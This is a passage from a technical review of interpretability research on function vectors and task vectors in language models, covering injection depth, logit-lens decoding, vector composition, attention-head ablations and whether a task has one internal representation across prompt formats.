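| Last item in a list | 95% | First item in a list | 78% |
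| Next letter | 92% | Upper case | 77% |
| Present to past tense | 96% | Present to "-ing" form | 95% |

The vector could produce the results in the last two rows by making capital letters or "-ing" forms more likely. Making particular letters more likely can't explain the first row. The first item of "a, b, c" is "a" and the last is "c", but over many lists the same letters are answers to both tasks, so the vector must carry some information about which item to take.

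Antonyms and synonyms would make another good pair, but the synonym vector hardly works in GPT-J, so the comparison is one-sided.

These pairs are strong evidence against the simplest answer-set view, in which the task only adds a fixed bonus to certain words. They do not establish that the vector calls up a stored procedure, because it might instead encode a relation, such as "earlier in the sequence", that later layers combine with the query. The difference between encoding a relation and pointing to a procedure is small, and these experiments don't distinguish the two.

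### Why the depth of injection matters

In all the models Todd and colleagues tested, function vectors worked best when added at early and middle layers and lost most of their effect about two-thirds of the way through the network. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy falls sharply after layer 48 of 80, more steeply than in the smaller versions. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector triggers nonlinear computation in the middle layers. If the vector directly raised the logits of the right words, it should work at almost any layer, including the last, because layers only add to the hidden state.

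Transformers do contain something much closer to a direct push. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied the logit lens at every layer while models answered questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In GPT2-Medium, the final token's hidden state decoded to "Poland" at layer 18 and then abruptly to "Warsaw" at layer 19. The change came from the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that works on one position at a time. They found the same shift from query word to answer in models from GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, generally about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

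They then saved the vector that the feed-forward network had added for Poland and used it in new prompts that gave no hint of the task. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China", which the model was about to predict. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

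Across all the countries, the right capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. The equivalent vectors succeeded in 53.5% of cases for upper case and 7.8% for past tenses. These rates are low, although the average rank of the right capital improved from about tenth to third. In GPT-J, the method worked well for upper case and less well for the other two tasks. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, not in the many-to-one and many-to-many relations they tried.

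This is nearly the additive scheme of the answer-set view, in a real model. Apart from normalisation, the unembedding is linear, so a fixed vector added near the end adds a fixed amount to each word's score, whatever the query. The rest of the score must come from the word "China". One of the model's errors also seems to fit such a scheme. When asked in effect for the capital of Armenia, it produced "Vienna". Better word vectors can make this kind of arithmetic more accurate. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau did country-capital arithmetic on hidden states from Llama 2 7B and found the right capital about half the time. After they filtered the states through the weights of heads that copy word meanings, accuracy came close to that of ordinary in-context learning.

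Function vectors work early in the network and these offsets work late, so they are clearly different objects, but they may be two steps in one process. Function vectors stop working at roughly the depth where Merullo and colleagues see the answer replace the query word, and both studies include GPT-J. A function vector added early could cause the feed-forward networks to supply the offset, while one added late would come after those networks and could not affect them. Neither study tests this. If the two are linked in this way, the procedure that a function vector "points to" may for some tasks be just the addition of a fixed offset.

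Late injection might also fail for simpler reasons. Hidden states tend to grow in magnitude with depth, so a vector of fixed magnitude has less influence when it is added late. Part of the failure may also come from adding a vector instead of replacing the hidden state. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared function vectors with task vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B and found that task vectors stayed effective in later layers where function vectors did not. They suggest that adding a vector late can't correct what earlier layers have computed, whereas a task vector overwrites the hidden state.

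The success of the injections doesn't depend much on inserting the whole function vector at one layer. A function vector combines outputs from heads at different depths, which are never all added at the same layer in normal operation. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer, the results were about as good for most tasks, though worse for French and better for past tenses.

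Depth thus shows that later layers have to process the vector, but not what they do with it. A vector that marked the answer as a city would also need later layers to find a city connected with the query.

### Which words rise in probability

Todd and colleagues looked for traces of that processing in the next-token distribution. For a given query, they recorded how much the injected vector changed the log probability of each token. After "South Africa", the capital vector raised these tokens in GPT-J the most:

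| Start of a city name | Change | Word the vector decodes to | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pret(oria) | +4.7 | London | +1.3 |
| Johannes(burg) | +4.2 | Moscow | +1.1 |
| Dur(ban) | +4.0 | Paris | +1.0 |
| Cape (Town) | +3.9 | Bangkok | +0.3 |
| Kimber(ley) | +3.7 | Madrid | +0.2 |

If the task's contribution to each word's logit were a fixed bonus $s_{\text{task}}(y)$, the change would be

$$\Delta \log p(y) = s_{\text{task}}(y) - c(x)$$

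where $c(x)$ comes from the softmax and is the same for every word after a given query. How much the query itself favours a word drops out. London, which is among the top words that the vector decodes to, should then have gained at least as much as Pretoria. Instead Pretoria gained 3.4 more, which means that its probability grew about 30 times as much, assuming natural logarithms. So the network must have combined the vector with the query before the final layer.

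A fixed bonus may still explain part of the effect. With "Syria" as the query, London gained 2.2, Moscow 2.1, Paris 2.1 and Bangkok 1.3. Each gain is about 1 higher than with "South Africa", and $c(x)$ would produce a uniform shift like this. In this small sample, the vector seems to give capitals in general a modest fixed boost and the query's own cities a much larger one.

Johannesburg, Durban and Kimberley are not national capitals, and after "Syria" the biggest gains included Aleppo and Raqqa alongside Damascus. The vector promotes cities in the right country more than it singles out the capital. It still gets 83% of capitals right, probably partly because the model already tends to rank the capital above those other cities. The answer-set view is compatible with this if the vector specifies a class, such as cities, instead of adding a fixed bonus, and later layers pick members connected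 with the query.

For antonyms, the words that gain are harder to describe as a class. After "static", the largest gains were for "evolving", "flexible", "dynamic" and the beginning of "polymorphic", while "counterpart" gained 0.4 and "lesser" lost 0.3. The top four are all opposites of "static" in some sense, and a general boost for adjectives would not have favored them over other adjectives.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

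If function vectors have separate parts for separate aspects of a task, then it should be possible to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another to copy the last (France) and a third to give the capital of the first (Rome). From these they made a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

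$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

They built vectors for seven other "last item" tasks in the same way. For each task, they compared ten demonstrations with the usual function vector and the composed one, this time counting all queries:

| Task on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | GPT-J: usual vector | GPT-J: composed | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: usual vector | Llama 2 70B: composed |
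|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

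In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the demonstrations on three tasks, especially capitals, but was nearly useless for antonyms and French. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it did at least as well as the usual vector on every task, though it still failed on French. The method can be unreliable, because in the 13-billion-parameter version the composed vector for capitals scored 37%, compared with 73% for the usual vector. Composition doesn't fully explain the failures on French, since the usual vectors also did badly there.

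Where composition works, the vectors must encode the difference between "last" and "first" in a way that addition preserves. Which list item to use is not information about a set of answers, so this is another point against the simple answer-set view. It also fits rather badly with the comparison to a function's name, because adding the names of two functions in a program does not usually give the name of their combination. A vector that can be taken apart and reassembled describes the task, at least in part, rather than only naming it.

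Recent work extends this to images. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, extracted vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" from OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that read both pictures and text. They then tested combinations such as "above left". Given one example pair of objects $(x_1, y_1)$, they injected each basic vector $v_t$ in turn, noted the probability of the right object, and used these probabilities as weights:

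$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

With the combined vector, Qwen3-VL found the right object in a new picture 45.1% of the time, compared with 28.7% after four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo went from 8.1% to 16.8%. Any object may be above or below any other, so all the relations have the same possible answers, and the weights could not have worked by mixing different answer sets.

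Vectors taken straight from these models perform much worse without further training. On pictures of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL's vectors for the basic relations reached 23.3% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five other objects in the picture. Training the vectors on 1,000 examples raised this to 72.2%. Trained vectors are useful for controlling a model, but they are weaker evidence of what the model itself represents.

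### Task vectors that decode to descriptions

Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to task vectors in LLaMA 13B, and some of the words they found describe the task. The top ten tokens for the previous-letter task included "alphabet" and "preceding". The vector for translating French into English gave "English" and "equivalent", and the vector for capitals gave "capital", "cities" and "administrative" as well as "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". The descriptive words had not appeared in the prompts, so the model cannot have copied them.

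"Preceding" is not a possible answer to the previous-letter task, so the vector contains more than answers. But most of the words in these lists, such as "Mason", "Santi" and "bill", don't describe the task, and a reader who knows the task will easily notice the ones that do. A hidden state that decodes to "capital" may also just reflect that the prompt is about countries and capitals.

Hendel and colleagues tested the stability of task vectors more systematically. They made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and they clustered by task. The vectors therefore reflect the task more than the particular examples. Both views predict this, because tasks usually differ in both their answers and their procedures. Hendel and colleagues leave open how the model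 uses the vector.

### Do models depend on these heads?

Injection shows what a vector can cause. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to find out what the models depend on. They compared the effect of removing the heads that supply function vectors with the effect of removing induction heads, which copy from earlier in the prompt. If in-context learning were mostly copying, removing induction heads should do the most harm.

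Removing induction heads did less harm than removing function-vector heads, and the gap widened in larger models. Few heads were in the top 2% for both kinds, but the two groups are related, since the top heads of one kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while sparing the heads in the top 2% of the other group. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt accuracy about as little as removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly.

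The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the method selects them for their effect on in-context learning accuracy but selects induction heads only for where they attend. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by choosing heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others, though four of the 19 were variations on existing tasks. Their results disagree with earlier research partly because that research measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

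Yang and colleagues found that the heads promoting the answer set overlap strongly with induction heads, which seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's findings. But the two studies define induction heads differently. Yang and colleagues looked at attention to the labels in a prompt, while Yin and Steinhardt used repeated sequences of random tokens, so a head can pass the first test and fail the second. In GPT-J, for example, the ten function-vector heads attend mainly to the demonstrated answers, but Todd and colleagues found that only three of them score highly on random sequences.

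In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as strong induction heads and lose that behaviour as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps the model learn a more abstract computation. This is consistent with accuracy starting to improve when the induction heads appear, but we can't tell from the order of events what the later heads compute. Nor can we tell by removing them, since that would hurt performance whether they supplied a set of answers, a relation or a pointer to a procedure.

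### A harder test with negation

Most of these tasks map one word to another. Yanaka and Yamamoto chose tasks in which the model must analyse a sentence. In the easier one, it finds the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". In the harder one, it finds the scope of the negation, here "call customer service often", and copies it, brackets it or gives its last word.

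Injected vectors recovered about 90% of GPT-J's performance on finding the negating word and 80% of Qwen3-4B's. This is limited evidence for a portable procedure, because the task hardly separates finding the word from guessing it. The sentences contained only three negating words, "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that simply favoured "not" might do well. With ten demonstrations, the models got 62.0% and 64.3% right, no better than a simple baseline's 64.7%.

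Scope has no such short list of answers, and the vectors recovered between none and about half of the models' performance on it. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that answers of several words may be hard to convey in a vector, or that the models do not learn scope well enough from the demonstrations. The first explanation does not cover the last-word format, where the answer is one word. The second is plausible for GPT-J, which scored only 22.6% in the bracket format even with demonstrations, but less so for Qwen3-4B, which scored 69.8%. If Qwen3-4B has a procedure for marking scope, ten demonstrations can activate it much more reliably than one vector at the final token.

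## The view that a task has no single internal representation

The answer-set view and the procedure view differ on what a task representation contains, but both assume that each task has only one representation. The extraction methods encourage this assumption because each returns a single vector per task, usually from prompts that share one layout. Researchers have taken such vectors from hidden states, attention heads and feed-forward networks, and *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) says it is unsettled which of these activations are task vectors. When experimenters present one task in several ways, or compare several positions in one prompt, they mostly find several representations that each contribute to performing the task.

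### One relation in three prompt formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested whether a function vector stays the same when only the prompt's format changes. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, translation, past tense, plural, category ("apple → fruit") and cause and effect ("rain → wet"). They posed each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. A multiple-choice demonstration for antonyms might give "spherical", list four options including "flat" and "demand", and answer with the letter for "flat". They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, and ran them through Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

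They then ranked the attention heads in two ways. One ranking used Todd and colleagues' measure of causal effect, averaged over all three formats. The corrupted prompts here keep the answers but pair them with unrelated inputs, as in "house → cold, eagle → small".

The other ranking uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that characterises a component by which inputs produce similar activity in it. Let $v_i$ be a head's output on prompt $i$. The researchers compute the cosine similarity of $v_i$ and $v_j$ for every pair of prompts, and set $s_{ij}$ to 1 if the two prompts share a relation, whatever their format, and to 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

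$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \rho\big(\{\cos(v_i, v_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{s_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Suppose we have an open-ended and a multiple-choice prompt for antonyms, and one of each for plurals. If a head's outputs have a similarity of 0.9 for pairs of prompts that share a relation and 0.2 for all other pairs, the head scores 1. If the pairs that share a format have the 0.9 similarity instead, the head scores −0.5.

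The two rankings have almost no top heads in common:

| Model | Shared among top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The two lists are less distinct further down. Their top 100 heads have 28 in common, whereas two random sets of 100 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share about 10. So heads that encode the relation are more likely than others to have a causal effect, even though the highest-ranked heads on each list differ. Both kinds of head lie at similar depths.

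Opiełka and colleagues construct a concept vector, the counterpart of a function vector, by summing the outputs of the heads that best group prompts by relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for one relation are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within one type of question, function vectors have an average similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts cover seven relations. Concept vectors group by relation, with some trace of the format. This is expected, because their heads were selected for that grouping. The fact that the causal ranking does not select these heads is more informative.

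The function vectors still clustered by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with the word itself instead of a letter, so the difference between letters and words does not seem to fully explain the gap. The formats also differ in more than which heads they use. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the top ten for all three formats, but their outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

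### Strong effects and stable effects

To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts, with three demonstrations of one relation followed by two of English-to-French translation. Llama 3.1 70B tends to continue with the translation. After "salty", it gave 49% to the first token of the French word and only 2% to "sweet". The researchers then injected antonym vectors from each format. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

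| Injected vector | From English prompts | From French prompts | From multiple-choice prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "(" +53, "A" +1 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", so the French function vector carries both the relation and the language. The multiple-choice vector mainly promotes the bracket that precedes every answer letter. These results fit the answer-set view fairly well, since each function vector promotes the kind of token that came next in its own prompts. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did, which suggests a general signal for foreign words.

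The concept vector behaves more like an instruction to give the opposite, whatever the format. In another test, where the demonstrations were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), so the relation came from the vector and the language from the prompt.

Accuracy alone would understate this difference, so the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the full next-token distributions produced by injecting a vector from the matching format and one from another format. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models, by a wider margin for multiple-choice prompts than for French ones.

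Function vectors usually have a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats match, but the effect of concept vectors survives a change of format. Concept vectors have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Concept heads might detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or concept heads might belong to a backup circuit that isn't needed for ordinary prompts.

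The strength of the injections makes these results harder to interpret. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers multiplied the vectors by ten, a setting they had chosen using antonym prompts. If a function vector contains a large format component and a small task component, multiplying both by ten could make the bracket dominate the output. The result for "salty" shows that function vectors contain format information, but not that the antonym information in the multiple-choice vector is missing or different.

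### Instructions and demonstrations

A larger change of presentation is to replace the demonstrations with a description of the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They had a large Llama model write candidate instructions for about 50 tasks, and kept the five that worked best for each task and model. Their corrupted prompts used random tokens, passages of Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks instead of shuffled demonstrations.

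The resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so an instruction does produce something that a few heads carry and a researcher can transfer. But the heads mostly differ between the kinds of prompt. Of the top 20 heads for each kind, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The overlap in the larger models is still about ten times what chance would produce.

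Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they contain different information. In some models, however, adding one vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using the heads they had found with one kind of prompt and the activity those heads show on the other kind. Heads found with instructions usually made better vectors from demonstrations than the reverse. The researchers conclude that instructions draw on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations contribute less to following instructions. In support, they give the average effect of each set of heads on the probability of the right answer, here in percentage points:

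| Model | Demonstration heads, on demonstrations | Instruction heads, on demonstrations | Instruction heads, on instructions | Demonstration heads, on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The asymmetry appears in the absolute scores (0.29 against 0.18, and likewise in the table's other rows) but reverses in relative terms. The instruction heads have 16 to 25% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstrations, while the demonstration heads have 28 to 50% of the instruction heads' effect on instructions. Individual heads matter more when the model learns from demonstrations, whereas the effect of instructions is spread over more heads. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is therefore better evidence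 for the asymmetry than these scores.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes instruction vectors more effective. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version from each stage, the vectors improved after fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences, but hardly at all after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Yet accuracy on prompts with instructions rose only from 82.4% in the base version to 83.6% in the final one, so someone who saw only the answers would have had almost no sign of the internal change. In the Llama models, the heads specific to instructions lie several layers deeper than the demonstration heads before post-training, but at about the same depth afterwards. The main results come from injecting every vector at one fixed depth, but the overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers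 used the best layer for each model.

Three base models could already use the improved instruction vectors from their post-trained versions. Injecting one of these vectors brought each base model close to the accuracy that the same vector produced in the post-trained model, though it did little for the Llama 3.2 models. In the three models where injection worked, post-training seems to have changed how the model forms the vector from an instruction more than how later layers use it.

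### Representations that appear only where the model needs them

The representation of a task also varies within a single prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on prompts that alternate "Q:" and "A:". They took hidden states from the final colon, where Hendel and colleagues would take a task vector, and also from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". They injected each state at the matching position of a zero-shot prompt, searching for the best layer each time.

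States from the final colon restored the task, but states from the other positions had almost no effect on most tasks, even after 32 demonstrations. From any of these positions, however, a linear probe could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Vocabulary differences cannot fully explain this, because accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that use the same words. Li and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a passive record of the task throughout the prompt but does not form a representation that can drive behaviour until just before an answer.

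The test is harder for the earlier positions because a vector at the "Q", for example, can affect the answer only if attention heads in later layers carry its information to the final colon, where the model makes its prediction. In Qwen3 models, some of these earlier positions did work when the researchers filled them with a state from the final colon, so later layers can use information placed there. The states that normally occupy those positions must therefore lack something the final-colon state has, or hold it in a form that the later layers don't use.

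More demonstrations usually improved the vector at the final colon along with the model's own accuracy. Two counting tasks were exceptions. The models got better with more demonstrations at questions such as how many of "snake", "gold" and "indigo" are colours, but after 32 demonstrations the vector still recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results that a single vector doesn't hold.

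The limits of a single vector are clearest in tasks with several parts. In one such task, the model turns "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", giving an antonym, a capital and a French translation. With the vector from the final colon, the model can produce the antonym but little else. To find where the rest of the task was represented, the researchers took the states at the commas in the demonstrated prompt and injected them at the matching commas while the model was answering. Accuracy on the next item ranged from 20 to 46% across six models, compared with less than 1% when the colon's vector was injected at the commas instead. Even the matching states supported only the item immediately after. The vector for antonyms alone was also close to, but distinct from, the one for antonyms as the first part of a longer task.

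On some longer tasks, however, such as applying one operation to a whole list, the single vector kept working for several words. It tended to fail on tasks whose parts were unrelated.

Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina had reached a similar result a few months earlier in *One Task Vector is not Enough* (2025). They assembled 3,096 tasks, compared with a few dozen in earlier work, by taking instructions from an existing dataset and having Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each. The tasks include classifying topics, rewriting sentences and describing things. They gave Llama 3 8B seven demonstrations, and a language model scored its answers from 0 to 10 for correctness and for format.

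Task vectors worked best around layer 15 of 32, but only for a minority of tasks. One vector made the model translate a sentence into French, and another made it classify "World Cup football results" as sports. But when asked to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, the model with the vector repeated the words in different orders, although it could label each item when given demonstrations. Outputs consistently scored higher for format than for correctness. The vector often conveyed what sort of answer to give but not how to find it, as the answer-set view would predict.

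To see what was missing, the researchers had the model extract the colour, city and model of a car from an advertisement and write them as a structured record. With the ordinary task vector, the average probability of the right token at six points in the record ranged from 0.00 to 0.55, almost the same as with no injection. With hidden states from inside the last demonstration's record, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.93. A state that preceded "Berlin" in the demonstration led the model to write "Sydney" for a car in Sydney, so each state represented a step such as "now give the city" rather than simply carrying over the old answer.

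This is good evidence against the view that a single vector represents a whole complex task. It is weaker evidence about simple tasks, because a model that writes one token at a time needs a different state for the colour than for the city. A defender of the other views could accept that "extract these details" has several representations and still hold that "give the city" has one.

### The case for a common representation

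Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence of separate representations than it sounds. Suppose that a function vector is the sum of a part $u_f$ that depends only on the format and a part $w_t$ that depends only on the task:

$$v_{t,f} = u_f + w_t$$

Suppose all these parts are at right angles, with $\|u_f\|^2 = 0.9$ and $\|w_t\|^2 = 0.1$. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and one task in two formats has a cosine similarity of 0.1. This is close to the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, even though the task part in this example is identical in every format. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation should show up in the cosine similarity, but the cosine mostly reflects the largest part.

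Two other papers suggest that such a shared part exists. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) projected task vectors onto a small number of dimensions and measured how well they clustered with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.411 when the vectors were grouped by relation and −0.007 when they were grouped by prompt format, while the remaining dimensions retained more information about the format. Some of this separation is expected because the projection used dimensions that align with the tasks. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts and found average similarities of roughly 0.90 to 0.98 between prompt formats. But these formats differed less than open-ended and multiple-choice questions do, and the vectors represented concepts rather than demonstrated tasks.

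A common representation may also lie in heads that the causal ranking misses. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose outputs decode to a description of the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head's output decodes to "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and demonstrations, a far larger share than Davidson and colleagues found for function-vector heads.

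The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its ten top tokens is on a list of descriptive words in at least a tenth of the prompts. If an instruction contains the word "city", a head could also copy it instead of inferring it. But the patching results don't depend on the words alone. When the researchers copied the heads' average outputs into a bare prompt such as "Japan:" and scaled them up, outputs from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not. The gains ranged from about 10% of the model's performance on some tasks to 90% on others, so for many tasks this shared signal is only part of what the model uses.

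Even if the vectors really differ, they may lead to the same computation. Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. The most effective single head from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to English open-ended prompts by 0.23 on average, and the best from French prompts raised it by 0.41. Outputs that look almost unrelated can evidently produce the same behaviour. Patching open-ended outputs into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by at most 0.02, perhaps because choosing a letter takes steps that answering an open-ended prompt does not. The common computation may happen in the later "retrieval heads" that Yang, Li and colleagues describe, which decode to answers such as "Tokyo" and are also shared between instructions and demonstrations. Strengthening the lexical heads made more retrieval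 heads produce the right answer.

Davidson and colleagues concede that their method's failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists. A more direct test would be to subtract the average for its format from each function vector, then inject the remainder, without rescaling it, into prompts of a different format. If the remainder from multiple-choice antonym prompts promoted "sweet" instead of a bracket, function vectors would share a task component across formats.

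Testing whether models rely on that component would require removing it. Researchers could identify it from some formats and delete it in a format they had not used to find it. If the model then failed at antonyms but still formed plurals, and the same held in other formats, the formats would share a representation of antonyms that the model relies on. If deleting the component had no effect but deleting the format's own vector destroyed performance, the representations would be separate. Researchers would have to delete any backup circuits at the same time, because these could hide the model's reliance on the component.

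A model might represent a task in different ways but still use the same later computation to perform it. Researchers could test this by injecting vectors from several formats and disabling the same later heads and feed-forward layers each time. If this blocked the effect of every vector, the model would have many representations of the task but one procedure for carrying it out.

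## Whether a function vector can be rebuilt from the words it decodes to

The function vector for capitals decodes to the names of capital cities. If the vector contributes only those words, a vector built from the words and their probabilities should work as well as the original. Todd and colleagues tried building one in GPT-J.

They decode a function vector $v_t$ with the logit lens, which gives a distribution $Q_t = D(v_t)$ over the whole vocabulary. They keep the $k$ most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, which gives $Q_{tk}$. An optimiser then searches for a new vector that decodes to this distribution:

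$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}(Q_{tk}, D(v))$$

CE is the cross-entropy. It exceeds the KL divergence of $D(v)$ from $Q_{tk}$ by an amount that doesn't depend on $v$, so minimising one minimises the other. Finally, they inject the new vector into zero-shot prompts in place of the original. They did this with the top 100 words and with the whole vocabulary:

| Task | Original vector | From top 100 words | KL, top 100 | From all words | KL, all |
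|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 ± 2.0% | 4.8 ± 2.0% | 0.0033 | 39.6 ± 2.6% | 0.0137 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 ± 2.4% | 5.7 ± 2.2% | 0.0001 | 51.5 ± 11.6% | 0.0053 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 ± 2.7% | 58.1 ± 18.5% | 0.0002 | 29.0 ± 15.1% | 0.0019 |
| English to French | 44.7 ± 1.2% | 4.8 ± 1.7% | 0.0 | 42.0 ± 5.6% | 0.0056 |
| Present to past | 19.7 ± 5.9% | 4.4 ± 1.4% | 0.0052 | 6.8 ± 2.6% | 0.0139 |
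| Singular to plural | 47.0 ± 3.4% | 23.3 ± 6.1% | 0.0 | 27.4 ± 4.7% | 0.0145 |

The KL columns show how far the new vector's decoding still was from its target when the optimiser stopped.

Four of the six vectors built from 100 words had no visible effect. With them, GPT-J scored 4 to 6% on these tasks, about the same as without any injection. The vectors built from the whole vocabulary all fell short of the originals. The French vector kept 94% of the original's accuracy and the antonym vector 82%, while the vectors for capitals and past tenses kept only 35%.

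Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains needed information beyond its top decoded words, and the results support this. In an appendix, they also argue that a vector that boosts the same words by the same amounts does not recover the full performance. That claim is harder to defend, because a vector that boosted every word by exactly the same amounts would have to point in the same direction as the original.

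### What 100 words can test

The 100-word version is too strict a test of the answer-set view. One hundred words could cover about half of the answers in the capitals dataset, which has 197 countries, but only a small fraction of those in the antonym dataset (2,398 pairs) or the French dataset (4,705 pairs). A vector that favours 100 particular plurals will help with other plurals only to the extent that plural nouns have similar unembeddings. The test therefore shows that a short list of answers is not enough, but it does not rule out the full set.

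The target distribution also requires something that the original vector probably doesn't do. It gives no probability at all to the 50,000 or so words outside the list. If $S$ is the set of 100 words and $P$ is the distribution that the new vector decodes to, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = -\log P(S) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid S))$$

Neither term can be negative, so even for the worst match in the table, 0.0052 for past tenses, the new vector puts at least $e^{-0.0052}$, or 99.5%, of its probability on the 100 words. It lowers the probability of every other word, including correct answers that are not on the list.

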